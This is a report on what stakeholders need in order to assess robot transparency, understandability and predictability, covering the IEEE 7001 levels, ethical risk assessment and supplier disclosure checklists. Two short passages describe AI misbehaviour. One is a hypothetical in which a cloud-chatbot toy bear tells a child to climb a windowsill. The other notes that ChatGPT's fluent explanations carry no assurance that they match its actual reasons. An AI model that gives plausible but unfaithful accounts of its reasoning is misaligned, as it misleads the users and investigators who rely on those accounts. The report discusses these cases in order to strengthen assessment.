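# Transparency, understandability and predictability of robots: what stakeholders need in order to assess them

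## What the three requirements ask for

A robot is a programmed machine that senses its surroundings and moves in them with some independence from a human operator. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) describes a robot in its current draft robotics vocabulary as a powered mechanism with "a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. It counts a machine as autonomous to the extent that it can do its intended job without a person stepping in, by relying on its own state and what it senses. Factory arms, robot vacuum cleaners, pavement delivery carts and self-driving cars all fit this description.

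People need different information about a robot depending on their role. A hospital manager who buys a delivery robot wants to know whether it will block corridors. A safety inspector wants test evidence, an accident investigator wants to know why the robot turned left, and a visitor on crutches only wants to know which way it is about to go. All of them are stakeholders, which here means anyone who uses, certifies, investigates or litigates over a robot, and anyone it affects, including bystanders.

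*A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) includes three requirements about information. It presents the results of a September 2023 meeting at Schloss Dagstuhl, Germany, where roboticists, computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists met to work out what responsible robotics would involve. Transparency requires that all relevant parties have access to all available information about a robot and its behaviour that is relevant to their assessment of it. Understandability requires information about why the robot behaves as it does in particular situations, in a form that stakeholders can understand. Predictability requires that the relevant parties get any information they need to anticipate the robot's behaviour in current and future situations.

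The transparency requirement covers *available* information, while the predictability requirement covers information *necessary* for anticipating what the robot will do, whether or not anybody has it yet. This difference matters to anyone turning the requirements into a checklist. If a maker has never tested its delivery robot on wet floors, it has no results to withhold, so it can meet the transparency requirement. But it falls short on predictability until somebody runs the test. Similarly, opening the maker's records does not make a robot's swerve understandable if nobody can find out why it happened.

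Araiza-Illan and colleagues present the three requirements as consequences of eight values: dignity, autonomy, privacy, safety, trust, fairness, accountability and sustainability. They write that the values "imply" the requirements without giving the intermediate steps, but their definitions make the steps fairly easy to supply. They define trust as having good reason to believe that the robot is aligned with one's legitimate interests, and a good reason needs evidence. Accountability means being able to trace decisions, actions and changes back to specific actors, which requires records and some way of interpreting them. In *IEEE P7001*, a description of a draft standard on transparency, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) call accountability impossible without adequate transparency. Safety leads most directly to predictability, since people need to foresee how a robot will move in order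 to step out of its way.

The step from trust is the weakest. *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, the seminar's proceedings, edited by Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues, reports that one working group argued that trust matters most where robots are not, or cannot be, fully transparent, explainable and predictable. People often have to trust each other without fully knowing one another's motives and abilities. If the group is right, the three requirements supply good reasons for trust but are not its only source. Privacy is also difficult, because it is a reason both for and against transparency. A householder cannot guard against the camera in a vacuum cleaner unless she knows about it, but a full record of what the robot saw would include her.

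The participants chose the underlying values by repeated voting, and the authors say the selection is neither exhaustive nor ranked. They also acknowledge that they come mostly from the Global North and that they do not cover some aspects, such as the law. They did not settle how to measure explainability, predictability and understandability, and they list "operationalizing" them among the urgent gaps, which means turning them into something an engineer can build to and an inspector can check. They assign this work to engineers and philosophers and expect progress in the short term.

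### Why a body changes what people need to know

Much of the thinking about transparency comes from software, and Araiza-Illan and colleagues warn against applying it to robots without adapting it. They exclude chatbots, voice assistants and image-recognition programs from robotics because these have no moving body. They also exclude 3D printers, which move but follow their instructions without reacting to their environment.

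The most obvious difference is that a robot can injure people, often people who never agreed to deal with it. The roadmap's example is a pizza delivery robot that shares the pavement with people pushing strollers, children on their own and people with limited mobility. They cannot uninstall it, and it takes up space on the pavement even when it is switched off.

The other difference is how little time people may have. A bank customer refused a loan by a program can ask for the reasons a week later, but a pedestrian who meets a delivery robot has perhaps two seconds, no manual and no account with the maker. She can learn about the robot only from its appearance, signals and movement, and she will draw conclusions from the movement whether or not the designers intended it to convey anything. Araiza-Illan and colleagues point to research showing that people treat a body that moves by itself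 and seems to pursue a goal as a quasi-social actor with intentions. That habit may help if the motion reflects what the software is about to do, but it may equally mislead.

Having a body also makes a robot technically harder to explain. Farooq and Iqbal (2025), in *Towards Transparent Ethical AI*, note that robots combine many sensors and motors and must act in real time in changing surroundings, so an explanation has to cover many interacting inputs and keep pace with the action. They add that in safety-critical work, producing the disclosure may slow the robot's response, a problem software designers seldom face.

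### Four kinds of control

How hard the requirements are to meet depends heavily on the robot's policy, the part of its software that turns what it senses into actions.

The simplest policies are fixed rules. For example, a warehouse cart follows a marked route and stops when a sensor detects something within, say, a metre. An engineer wrote each rule, so an expert can identify which one applied, and a worker on the same floor can learn the cart's habits in a morning. People seem to value this. Araiza-Illan and colleagues report that end users in warehouses and factories typically prefer robots that keep to predefined paths and merely stop for obstacles, even when the robots can plan their own paths.

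A planner is software that receives a goal and computes the steps to reach it. It typically holds a map, scores each possible move (on distance, time and closeness to people), searches for a sequence with a good total score that reaches the goal, and searches again when something blocks the way. An engineer can read the reasons for its choices, for example that a cart went left because the right-hand route scored worse. A bystander cannot see the map or the scores, and the same goal may produce a different route tomorrow.

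With a learned policy, a neural network converts camera images or joint readings into motor commands. Training adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, until its outputs resemble human demonstrations or earn high scores by trial and error. Nobody writes the rule that connects sensing to movement, so an investigator will not find a line of code that means "stop for people". Winfield and colleagues single out neural networks, and systems that keep learning in use, as cases where transparency might be very difficult to design in.

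Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are the newest and largest of the learned policies. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes them as taking in images, language and the robot's state, and producing physical actions. Developers usually start with a model that already links pictures and text from the web and train it further on robot data. In one well-known family, π0, a smaller network attached to that model generates short runs of continuous movement. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that most recent VLAs have between three and seven billion parameters. It also reviews evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Because people can instruct such a robot in ordinary words, they can easily assume that they also understand how it works.

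Many machines mix these kinds. For example, a learned vision system may feed a planner, while a fixed rule controls the emergency stop. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a competition for simulated household robots, used a VLA for most tasks but used an agent built on the general-purpose language model GPT-6 Astra for 14 of them. Anyone assessing such a robot would have to ask which controller was in charge at the moment in question.

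### Meeting one requirement and missing the others

The easiest combination to find is a system that is open but not understood. The developers of π0.5, a member of the π0 family, published its code and weights in September 2025. This made the model more transparent, because anyone with suitable hardware can run, retrain or test it, and competition teams still build on it more than a year later. But the weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why a robot arm reached for the wrong cup. Researchers are still running experiments to find out how such models work internally. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) cites one 2026 work that traces internal representations to diagnose VLAs and another that searches for features a human can interpret. Araiza-Illan and colleagues say that transparency in the robot itself is less about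 "seeing the code" than about its behaviour and intent.

The roadmap's autonomous truck is an example of the reverse case. Because the truck is heavy, its inertia will keep it moving in roughly the same direction and at roughly the same speed for the next moment, though it may brake, accelerate or turn slightly. An observer can predict this without knowing anything about the algorithms, even if the maker keeps every document secret and nobody can explain why the truck chose its lane.

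A truck at 80 km/h travels about 22 metres per second. If hard braking slows it by 5 metres per second every second, it covers just under 20 metres in the first second, compared with 22 at constant speed, so the observer's uncertainty about its position is less than three metres. After five seconds, the truck has either travelled 111 metres or stopped at 49, depending on the software. Inertia therefore lets the observer predict the truck's behaviour in some of what the definition calls immediate situations. To predict its behaviour in future situations, such as a blocked junction or a dog on the road, the observer needs information about the policy and its tested performance.

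A robot can also be understandable without being transparent or predictable. Winfield and colleagues imagine the user of a care robot asking "why did you do that?" and, at a more demanding level, "what would you do if I fell down?" Suppose the robot's software can handle only the first question and truthfully reports that it stopped because the camera detected a foot in its path. The user now understands why it stopped, but she still doesn't know what will happen if she falls, and an inspector who wants the maker's failure records still doesn't have them.

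The three requirements overlap somewhat. Once someone has worked out a reason for a robot's behavior or a forecast of it, that becomes available information relevant to assessment, and a maker who withholds it also fails on transparency. An assessor can still check the requirements one at a time, and should, because each needs different evidence. Transparency requires access to documents and records, understandability requires reasons that the audience can follow, and predictability requires forecasts that come true.

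### The same words with other meanings

The three terms have other senses elsewhere in the field, and even within the roadmap itself. In their longer discussion of understandability, Araiza-Illan and colleagues equate it with legibility, meaning how confidently a user can infer a robot's goal from its plan. This differs from the property they defined, because a reaching arm may show early and clearly which cup it is going for while nobody can find out why it chose that cup. Their discussion also narrows predictability to mean that the robot's plan matches what an observer expects *for a known goal*, a condition that the truck example a few paragraphs later does not need.

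Researchers have long used these terms inconsistently. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 32 papers on robots and virtual characters. "Transparency" appeared most often in the titles, followed by "explainability", while a few used "understandability", "predictability", "expressivity" or "communicability". The terms referred to much the same idea, telling a human about the machine's inner workings. Some definitions conflict directly. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* quotes one author for whom transparency is "essentially the opposite of unpredictability", whereas in the research that *Should robots display what they hear?* draws on, transparency concerns what the robot is doing and explainability concerns why.

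Standards bodies and psychologists divide these concepts differently. The AI vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, whose terms appear in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, comes closest to the roadmap's list. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) use transparency as the umbrella term in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*. So do the psychologists and roboticists Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, where they develop a questionnaire on how transparent a robot seems to people.

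| Source | Transparency | Reasons for behaviour | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Araiza-Illan and colleagues, list of requirements | Access to available information that bears on assessment | Understandability: reasons in a form stakeholders can understand | Information necessary to anticipate behaviour |
| Araiza-Illan and colleagues, later discussion | Openness about the design process, and about the robot's behaviour and intent | Understandability as legibility: the observer can infer the goal | The plan matches expectations for a known goal |
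| Winfield and colleagues | Honest, meaningful information about the causes of behaviour | Explainability: the part of transparency that non-experts can access | A benefit that transparency brings to users |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Appropriate information about the system reaches stakeholders | Explainability: the important factors behind a result, in understandable form | Stakeholders can make reliable assumptions about outputs |
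| Mazzola and colleagues | Umbrella term for being understandable to humans | Explainability: communicating the reasons behind decisions | Motion matches expectations for a known goal |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | An overall impression in the person's mind | Explainability, one component of that impression | Predictability, another component |

From here on, this report uses the definitions in the roadmap's list. Transparency concerns access, understandability concerns reasons, and predictability concerns the means to anticipate what the robot will do. Two narrower terms describe movement. Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, while legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it early. An explanation states why the robot did, or will do, one thing rather than another, and it is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the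 action. The report uses "explainability" only where a source does.

An assessor who mixes the vocabularies can pass a robot that should fail. The published weights of a VLA, for example, count towards transparency on the roadmap's definition, but not on that of Winfield and colleagues if the stakeholder cannot interpret them. Two inspectors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same robot and both be right by their own standard. A maker who works from the draft standard might also add a function that explains single actions, call the robot transparent because explainability is a subset of transparency, and withhold the test records. Winfield and colleagues caution that an explanation does not necessarily make a system's actions completely transparent.

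Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that when people understand something, they may also feel that it is predictable. Users who liked a robot's explanation could therefore rate the robot as highly predictable on a questionnaire without ever having tried to forecast what it will do. To find out whether they can, an assessor has to ask them for forecasts and compare these with the robot's behaviour.

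## Deciding how much each stakeholder should be told

A hospital that orders a cleaning robot has to decide what information each stakeholder should get about it. It can take much of the structure for that decision from IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. IEEE approved the standard in December 2021, published it in March 2022 and still lists it as active (IEEE, 2022). Winfield and colleagues describe an earlier draft and apply it to two invented robots. They explain many of their choices because they knew of no previous standard on transparency.

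Before or during design, a maker or buyer can use the standard to write a System Transparency Specification, which lists what the robot and its designers must provide. For an existing robot, an assessor uses it to write a System Transparency Assessment, which records what the robot and its designers already provide. The standard covers software as well as robots. IEEE leaves designers to work out how to build the transparency in.

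Under the standard, only honest, meaningful information about the causes of behaviour counts as transparency. The information may come from the system or its designers, and its form and level of detail must suit the stakeholder. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), a study of how designers react to the standard, reports that a later draft replaces "honest" with "truthful". The change makes little difference to an assessor, because Winfield and colleagues already took "honest" to exclude anything false or deceptive. But "truthful" fits better where a program generates the statement and nobody intends anything by it.

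### Five groups and a scale from 0 to 5

IEEE 7001 divides stakeholders into five groups. Users need a simple way to find out what the robot is doing and why, so they can begin to predict its behaviour. The wider public, including bystanders, should be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine and whether it is recording them. Safety certifiers need evidence that the maker has verified the robot (checked that it works correctly) and validated it (checked that it suits its purpose). At higher levels of transparency, they may also need source code, test materials and details of the training data. Accident investigators need a record of what happened before and during the accident, ideally including the robot's internal decisions. Lawyers and expert witnesses use the information given to the other groups, and may also ask how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

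These groups are broad. In a hospital, the manager who buys the robot and the cleaner who empties it both count as users, but they need different things. People can also take up the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that are not their own, as they did in interviews cited in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025). For that reason, the paper leaves stakeholder groups out of its scoresheet, which covers only explanations. A specification still needs some grouping, but its writer can split "users" into managers, operators and cleaners.

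For each group, the scale runs from 0, no transparency, to 5, the most the drafters thought achievable. Each level describes something that is demonstrably present or absent, so an assessor answers yes or no. The drafters set level 1 so that most well-designed robots of the time could meet it. They made the higher levels harder in order to push designers beyond existing practice.

The table gives two versions of the levels for users. The first is Winfield and colleagues' abbreviated version for robots. The second comes from the August 2021 draft, which applies to all autonomous systems and which Schor and colleagues showed to designers.

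| Level | Abbreviated version for robots | August 2021 draft, all systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or none |
| 1 | A user manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | Accessible information, with scenarios and general principles of operation |
| 2 | The manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the previous action in displayed or spoken text | A function that briefly and immediately explains the most recent activity |
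| 4 | A "what would you do if …?" function | A function that briefly and immediately explains the system's activity in a given situation |
| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

In the roadmap's terms, level 3 serves understandability, and level 4 serves predictability.

For accident investigators, the abbreviated levels for robots are:

| Level | What the investigator gets |
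|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that captures the situation around the robot before and during an accident and can play it back |
| 2 | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs (signals to motors and similar parts) |
| 3 | The same log in an existing open or industry-standard format, with the robot's high-level decisions added |
| 4 | The level 3 log, with the reasons for those decisions added |
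| 5 | The level 4 log, with tools from the designers that help investigators visualise it |

The investigator levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. This is because most levels add something to the same log, and a reason is of little use without the decision it explains. The user levels are not cumulative, because they describe separate products. A designer can supply the simulation without the manual, or a robot that answers "what would you do if I fell?" but cannot explain what it has just done. A buyer whose contract specifies only "user level 4" may therefore receive neither a manual nor a "why" function. The contract should list every user level the buyer wants, but it only needs to name the highest investigator level.

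### Using ethical risk to choose the level

Winfield and colleagues recommend using an ethical risk assessment to decide how much each stakeholder should be told, which the scale does not determine. They point to BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, for this. *RoboTED* (2020), a Robohub article by Alan Winfield, who chaired the IEEE 7001 working group, defines the key terms. An ethical harm is anything likely to compromise "psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and ethical risk is the probability of harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. In Winfield's example, the team lists the hazards, rates each risk as high, medium or low, and records what would reduce it.

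The toy bear in that example shows how a risk can determine a transparency level. The bear had no data log, which made it almost impossible to investigate an accident. The assessors recommended a recorder, which raises the toy from level 0 to level 2 for investigators.

Most cases need more judgement, because Winfield and colleagues give no formula that turns a "high" risk into a level 4. A workable approach is to ask, for each serious hazard, what information would let somebody prevent the harm or find its cause, and then to choose the lowest level that supplies it. The result depends on who takes part, since a team of healthy engineers could easily overlook what frightens a patient with dementia. Winfield calls the process subjective and warns that it will not necessarily expose every risk. Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) present *X-HAZOP*, a family of methods for finding the ethical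 hazards of assistive robots. They add that these hazards differ between groups of people, and that technology may already have marginalised the users of such robots.

### A hospital cleaner and a talking bear

In the first worked example, NextVac, a fictional maker of household robot vacuum cleaners, writes a transparency specification for a model it wants to sell to hospitals, clinics and care homes. It visits such places, talks to staff and cleaning contractors, and drafts the specification from what it learns. It then produces an initial product design, assesses the design's ethical risks, and repeats the cycle until the design is feasible and deals with those risks. The levels in the first draft of the specification may therefore change.

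The second example is an assessment of RoboTED, the toy bear. It has cameras for eyes, touch sensors, and motorised limbs that let it shuffle and crawl. It connects over WiFi to speech recognition and a chatbot in the cloud. It learns its owner's face and name, tells stories, and lets parents watch, listen and speak through it remotely.

| Group | nextVac: level required and why | RoboTED: level found and the evidence |
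|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2. Staff need a full manual on use and maintenance, and an interactive online guide. Levels 3 and 4 are unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours, which lights and sounds indicate | 1 and 2. A manual for parents covers addiction, deception, over-trust, hacking and the deletion of data. Parents and children also have an online visual guide |
| Public | 1 and 2. People can see that it is a machine and what it is doing. Physical cues show where the sensors are, and public information explains what data it stores, none of it personal | 1. It announces itself as a robot when it powers up or wakes |
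| Certifiers | 3. They get safety certification, descriptions of the system and its validation, and a simulation | 2. It has a certificate under a European standard for electric toys, with descriptions of the system and its validation |
| Investigators | 3. The log includes high-level decisions but no personal data. Levels 4 and 5 are not essential because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn | 2. It has a data log, on the assumption that the maker followed the recommendation to add one |
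| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4. The company has certified quality management (level 1), an ethical risk assessment (2), ethical governance (3) and complete audit trails (4) | 2. They can see an ethical risk assessment |

The nextVac specification helpfully also gives reasons for the levels it does not require, so readers can dispute them. The company's promise that the log will hold no personal data needs checking, because the investigator levels call for a playback of the robot's surroundings and a record of its sensor inputs. Meeting both commitments looks feasible if the robot has only bump and distance sensors. If it navigates by camera, its sensor inputs include images of patients in their beds, and the company has to remove those images or give up one of the commitments.

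RoboTED's level for investigators needs closer examination. Suppose a five-year-old climbs onto a windowsill, falls, and says that the bear told her to. With a level 2 log, an investigator can find out when the bear moved, what its microphone and cameras picked up, and what commands it received. The log probably also includes what the bear said, although a maker might argue that a loudspeaker is not an actuator and leave the speech out.

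Even if the log does contain the sentence "climb up and look", she still has several possible explanations. The speech recognition may have misheard the child, or the chatbot may have been continuing a story about a mountain. A parent, or an intruder, may have been speaking through the toy. Some of the evidence would be on the company's servers rather than in a recorder inside the bear. The record of high-level decisions at level 3 might show whether the bear was telling a story or relaying a caller, and the reasons at level 4 might show how it had interpreted the child's speech. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the same gap in driverless cars, whose simple recorders showed what had gone wrong but not why.

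RoboTED's levels are also too low to copy into a specification for a conversational toy. NextVac may omit the reasons for decisions because its cleaner has few behaviours and does not learn. RoboTED holds open-ended conversations and learns to recognise its owner, so by the same argument it needs level 4, yet it has a lower level than the vacuum cleaner. Its level for the public is lower as well, although a visiting child is unlikely to guess that the bear's eyes are cameras. Winfield and colleagues never call these levels sufficient, since an assessment only records what a robot has. A better specification would require level 4 for investigators and state that it covers the cloud services too.

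### Where the levels are weak

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one stakeholder group. Level 1 for users is a manual, which Winfield and colleagues say practically every robot already has. A maker could therefore advertise a delivery robot as compliant while giving investigators, certifiers and pedestrians nothing. Winfield and colleagues call the claim "system x is compliant" misleading and want the result for each group reported instead. Buyers should insist on all five results and treat a claim of compliance without them as nearly worthless.

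The yes-or-no test is also less clear-cut than it looks. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them, showing each interviewee one of user levels 1 to 3 in one of two scenarios taken from the standard. Four found their level appropriate, eleven found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate. One engineer said he could not tell whether he had met level 1, because the text did not specify who the users were or what they needed to know. Both scenarios concerned software (credit scoring and the moderation of online videos), so the interviewees' judgments of the levels may not apply to robots. The engineer's problem would also arise with robots, since "accessible information" is just as vague for a vacuum cleaner. A specification can fix this by stating who the manual is for and which questions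 it must answer.

Another reason to list user levels individually is that a higher level does not always take more effort from the maker. In the survey, half of the 32 respondents rated interactive training material (level 2) as difficult to provide, compared with 11 of 31 for an explanation of the latest activity (level 3). Level 5 was still rated difficult most often, by 26 of 32.

Some levels also called for techniques that barely existed in 2021. Winfield and colleagues say that the "why" and "what if" functions went beyond the state of the art in robotics, though methods were emerging. Level 3 for investigators requires a standard log format, which existed for cars but not for robots in general. By contrast, the draft that Schor and colleagues quote describes all levels as "technically feasible". An unreachable level can still serve as a target, but requiring it in a purchase contract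 encourages the supplier to satisfy the wording without fulfilling its purpose.

Language models can now produce a fluent answer to almost any "why" question. When Winikoff and colleagues questioned ChatGPT about its recommendations for city visits, it did well on the range of explanations it offered, but they found no information on any steps taken to make the explanations match the actual reasons. They also scored the planning software of a mobile service robot that serves coffee. The software logs what it did and why, so its explanations are reliable, but the developers have to put them together by hand. An assessor who checks only whether a "why" function is present would pass ChatGPT at user level 3 and fail the coffee robot.

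The standard's definition should prevent this, because it does not count an untruthful explanation as transparency. But Winikoff and colleagues note that the assessment of a medical diagnosis program in the standard's appendix does not address whthe explanations are truthful. They want the assessor to record how reliable the explanations are and what the developers did to make them reliable. Anyone who specifies user level 3 or 4 should add that requirement.

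### What has happened since the draft

Schor and colleagues report no significant changes, for the purposes of their study, between the August 2021 draft and the published standard, including in the user levels and definitions. The investigator table above summarizes an earlier draft, so a contract should take its wording from the published text, which IEEE offers as a PDF.

Nearly five years after publication, IEEE 7001 assessments of real robots are hard to find. The nearest case is *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, by McGinn, Scott and colleagues, again including Winfield. It combines the BS 8611 method with a planning tool called the ethics canvas to carry out the risk assessment that should come before the choice of levels. Winfield and colleagues named two signs of success for the standard, its use on real systems and the development of more specific standards from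 it, for example for vehicles or healthcare. IEEE currently lists no active projects for the working group. Until outsiders publish assessments, nobody can say whether two assessors would give the same robot the same levels.

### A checklist that starts from people

*Robots and Transparency* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) approaches the problem from data protection law and gives developers a checklist of five tasks. First, they map who collects personal data and how, where it goes, who processes it, how long it stays there and when it is erased. Second, they identify the places of use and the main user groups, with each group's background knowledge, interests and impairments. Third, they adapt the information to each group and choose a suitable medium. Fourth, they test whether people use the transparency functions, how they react and what they have understood, and revise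 accordingly. Fifth, they guide users to these functions and give them a choice in how to use them.

IEEE 7001 mainly lacks user testing. NextVac meets the first level for the public if its cleaner has lights and sounds that indicate what it is doing, even if a confused patient in a corridor does not understand an amber light. Felzmann and colleagues warn that methods which work for other people may fail with vulnerable users. But their checklist has no levels that a buyer could write into a contract, and it does not require an accident log. They also left applying it to particular robots for later work. The checklist and the standard work well together if a team uses the checklist to find out what people need, IEEE 7001 to set what the maker must supply, and user tests to check the result.

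Felzmann and colleagues also list what different parties want from transparency, adapting Adrian Weller's list. They include the deploying organisation, which IEEE 7001 does not treat as a stakeholder. It may offer explanations to make people comfortable enough to keep using the product, or to lead them into a purchase. An assessor who reads a friendly explanation should ask which of these purposes it serves.

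### Reasons to tell some people less

Disclosing more can do harm even when it takes no extra effort, most obviously by compromising privacy. Winfield and colleagues note that some of RoboTED's explanations could reveal personal information about the child who owns it. If a visitor asks why the bear called her Anna, a truthful answer may disclose whose face it has stored. The log that an investigator needs could also contain months of a family's conversations.

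Security is another reason to limit disclosure. Winfield and colleagues observe that secrecy is often a first line of defence, and a detailed account of how a robot authenticates remote commands would help someone trying to hijack it. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper, recommends that standards require recorders that keep a robot's sensor input and, if possible, its reasoning from the minutes before an accident, but it warns that these recorders would give data thieves another point of attack.

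Makers also have trade secrets, which matter most at the higher levels for certifiers, where source code and the origin of the training data may be required. A competitor could profit from both, so it is reasonable for makers to want to keep them from the public. But Winikoff and colleagues warn that developers may be reluctant to be open when an answer would reveal a weakness in the system. A list of failed tests may be commercially sensitive too, but a certifier needs to see it.

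Araiza-Illan and colleagues add a reason specific to robots: bystanders can abuse a fully predictable robot. Teenagers who know that a delivery robot always stops for a person can trap it on the pavement for an hour. Secrecy is a poor remedy, because anyone can discover the rule by stepping in front of the robot, and a woman with a pushchair needs to know that it will stop for her. The maker has a better case for withholding how the robot gets away from people who block it and when it calls for help.

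Finally, information can mislead its audience. Felzmann and colleagues review studies with mixed results, in which greater transparency sometimes had little effect and sometimes made people think worse of the robot. They cite Kerstin Fischer's argument that people who learn of a robot's advanced abilities assume it has the simpler ones too. Winfield and colleagues mention an experiment in which explanations made people over-confident in a model. When information misleads people, the remedy is usually to rewrite it and test it again. Accurate information should not be withheld just because it makes people think less of a robot.

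An assessor can weigh these reasons for each piece of information by asking who would act on it, what harm could follow if that group had it, and whether a narrower form would serve as well. IEEE 7001 allows this because it treats the groups independently, so a robot can have level 4 for investigators and level 2 for the public. For a pavement delivery robot, pedestrians might learn that it stops for people, where its cameras are, how long it keeps the images and whom to call. The operator would also know how it frees itself. Certifiers would see the source code and the failed tests under a confidentiality agreement. Investigators would get the full log, including the reasons for the robot's actions, but only for the minutes around an incident. The law may limit these choices by making some disclosures compulsory.

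Under this arrangement, the public relies on people who can see information it cannot, so it works only if those people exist and are independent of the maker. When a maker says that its test results are too sensitive to publish, the assessor should ask who outside the company has read them. If nobody has, confidentiality does not justify keeping them in the company, because a certifier can read them under a confidentiality agreement. The specification can record each decision to withhold information, as nextVac's does for the levels it does not require, by listing the item, the reason for withholding it and the body that has access.

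## Checking what the maker discloses before use

Once a hospital has decided what each group needs to know about a robot, it has to get that information from the maker and judge its quality. It should ask before signing the contract, while the maker still wants the sale. Seven subjects cover most of what matters: the robot's intended use and operating conditions (the places, weather, tasks and people it is fit for), its known failures, the test evidence, the origin of its training data, what the robot records about people, whether and when a remote human takes control, and what software updates change.

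Safety engineers use assurance cases to set out such answers so that outsiders can judge them. An assurance case starts from a claim, for example that a robotaxi service is acceptably safe in a particular city centre. It breaks this into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and states the assumptions. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted the method after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) extend it from safety to ethics in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. They stress that a case always concerns a defined application in a defined environment, and that laying out the argument lets other people challenge it.

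A buyer can apply the same test to a single answer. "Our robot is safe around patients" includes no setting, evidence or assumptions, and hardly anything that happened on a ward would clearly contradict it. Suppose the maker instead reports that in 400 trials on dry, level floors, at 0.8 metres per second, the robot always stopped before touching a walking adult, and that nobody has tested it around people using crutches or wheelchairs. A nurse can then see that the tests don't cover many of her patients. The answer could still be false, so she should ask for the test report and try the robot herself, using the answer to decide what to try.

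The table shows the difference for an invented hospital delivery robot.

| Subject | Empty answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and operating conditions | "Suitable for all indoor environments" | The floors, slopes, lighting, crowds and lifts it can handle, and what it does when it meets anything else |
| Known failures | "No known issues" | A dated list of failures in testing and use, with the circumstances and what staff should do |
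| Test evidence | "Extensively tested" | The software version, place, participants, number of trials and failures, and who ran the tests |
| Training data | "Trained on diverse real-world data" | Where the data came from, which places and people it shows, what is missing, and whether customers' recordings go into it |
| Records about people | "We take privacy seriously" | What each sensor records, what leaves the robot, where it goes, how long it stays there and who can open it |
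| Remote control | "Human support is available when needed" | What triggers it, how often it happens, what the operator can see, hear and do, and how people nearby can tell |
| Software updates | "Always up to date" | What changed in the robot's behaviour, which tests the maker repeated, and whether the buyer can postpone or reverse the update |

Assessors should ask about operating conditions first, because the maker's other answers depend on them. A hospital that mops its corridors every night can't rely on a low failure rate measured on dry floors. Assessors should be most wary of the answer "no known issues", because a maker can give it truthfully after hardly looking for any. They should then ask what the maker has not tested.

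Training data matters only for robots with a learned policy. Knowing where the data came from suggests where to test the robot, though it isn't enough to predict what the policy will do. If every recording shows young adults in a laboratory kitchen, the first trials should take place in a cluttered kitchen with an older person in it. A company that builds on someone else's vision-language-action model may not know everything the model was trained on. It can still give a useful answer by naming the model and stating what it doesn't know about the training data.

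A maker can easily leave remote control out of a sales pitch because it doesn't show in a demonstration. A viewer watching a video of a home robot loading a dishwasher cannot tell whether software or a person in another city moved its arms. If it was a person, the video is no evidence of what the robot can do alone, and after delivery a stranger may be looking into the buyer's kitchen. The buyer should ask who or what controlled the robot in each demonstration, and for what share of their working time humans control the robots already in use. Without that figure, the buyer cannot judge a promise that operators step in "only when necessary".

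An update can make all the maker's other disclosures out of date. If the robot follows fixed rules, an engineer can list the ones that changed. But retraining a learned policy may alter how the robot acts in situations nobody meant to affect, so a list of new features does not describe the change. The maker has to repeat the tests, or at least say which results no longer hold.

### What people ask when they get the chance

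These questions suit a professional buyer, but people without a technical role ask many of them too. In *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025), 22 people in Cambridge considered the ethics of robots that coach people in mental wellbeing. Six visitors to a science festival tried a small robot. Twelve attendees of a conference for women in computer science and four academics interested in the history and philosophy of science watched a video instead. All 22 filled in a worksheet on ethical issues and then discussed it with the researchers.

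Participants wanted to know how anyone could tell the robot was safe, and some called for tests on a wide range of people. They asked what data it collects, where the data is physically stored, who can see it and whether it is confidential. One doubted that users could trust a robot if it was unclear how their data was used. The academics said they would refuse such a robot if their employer could see what it recorded. They feared that an employer seeking a "gold standard" for wellbeing might require staff to use one. They were less worried about a healthcare provider.

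The sample is small and far from representative, and the worksheet listed data security and transparency, so it is unsurprising that participants raised both. Their question about who owns the robot is more informative, because it was not among the worksheet's six headings. Axelsson and colleagues found that participants used "owning the robot" as shorthand for owning its data, and they take this as a sign that people do not know how such robots store data and pass it to other companies' software. A maker's privacy notice may therefore list every sensor without telling people what they want to know, which is who is behind the robot and what that party wants. A clinic or employer that lends out robots can answer this better than the maker.

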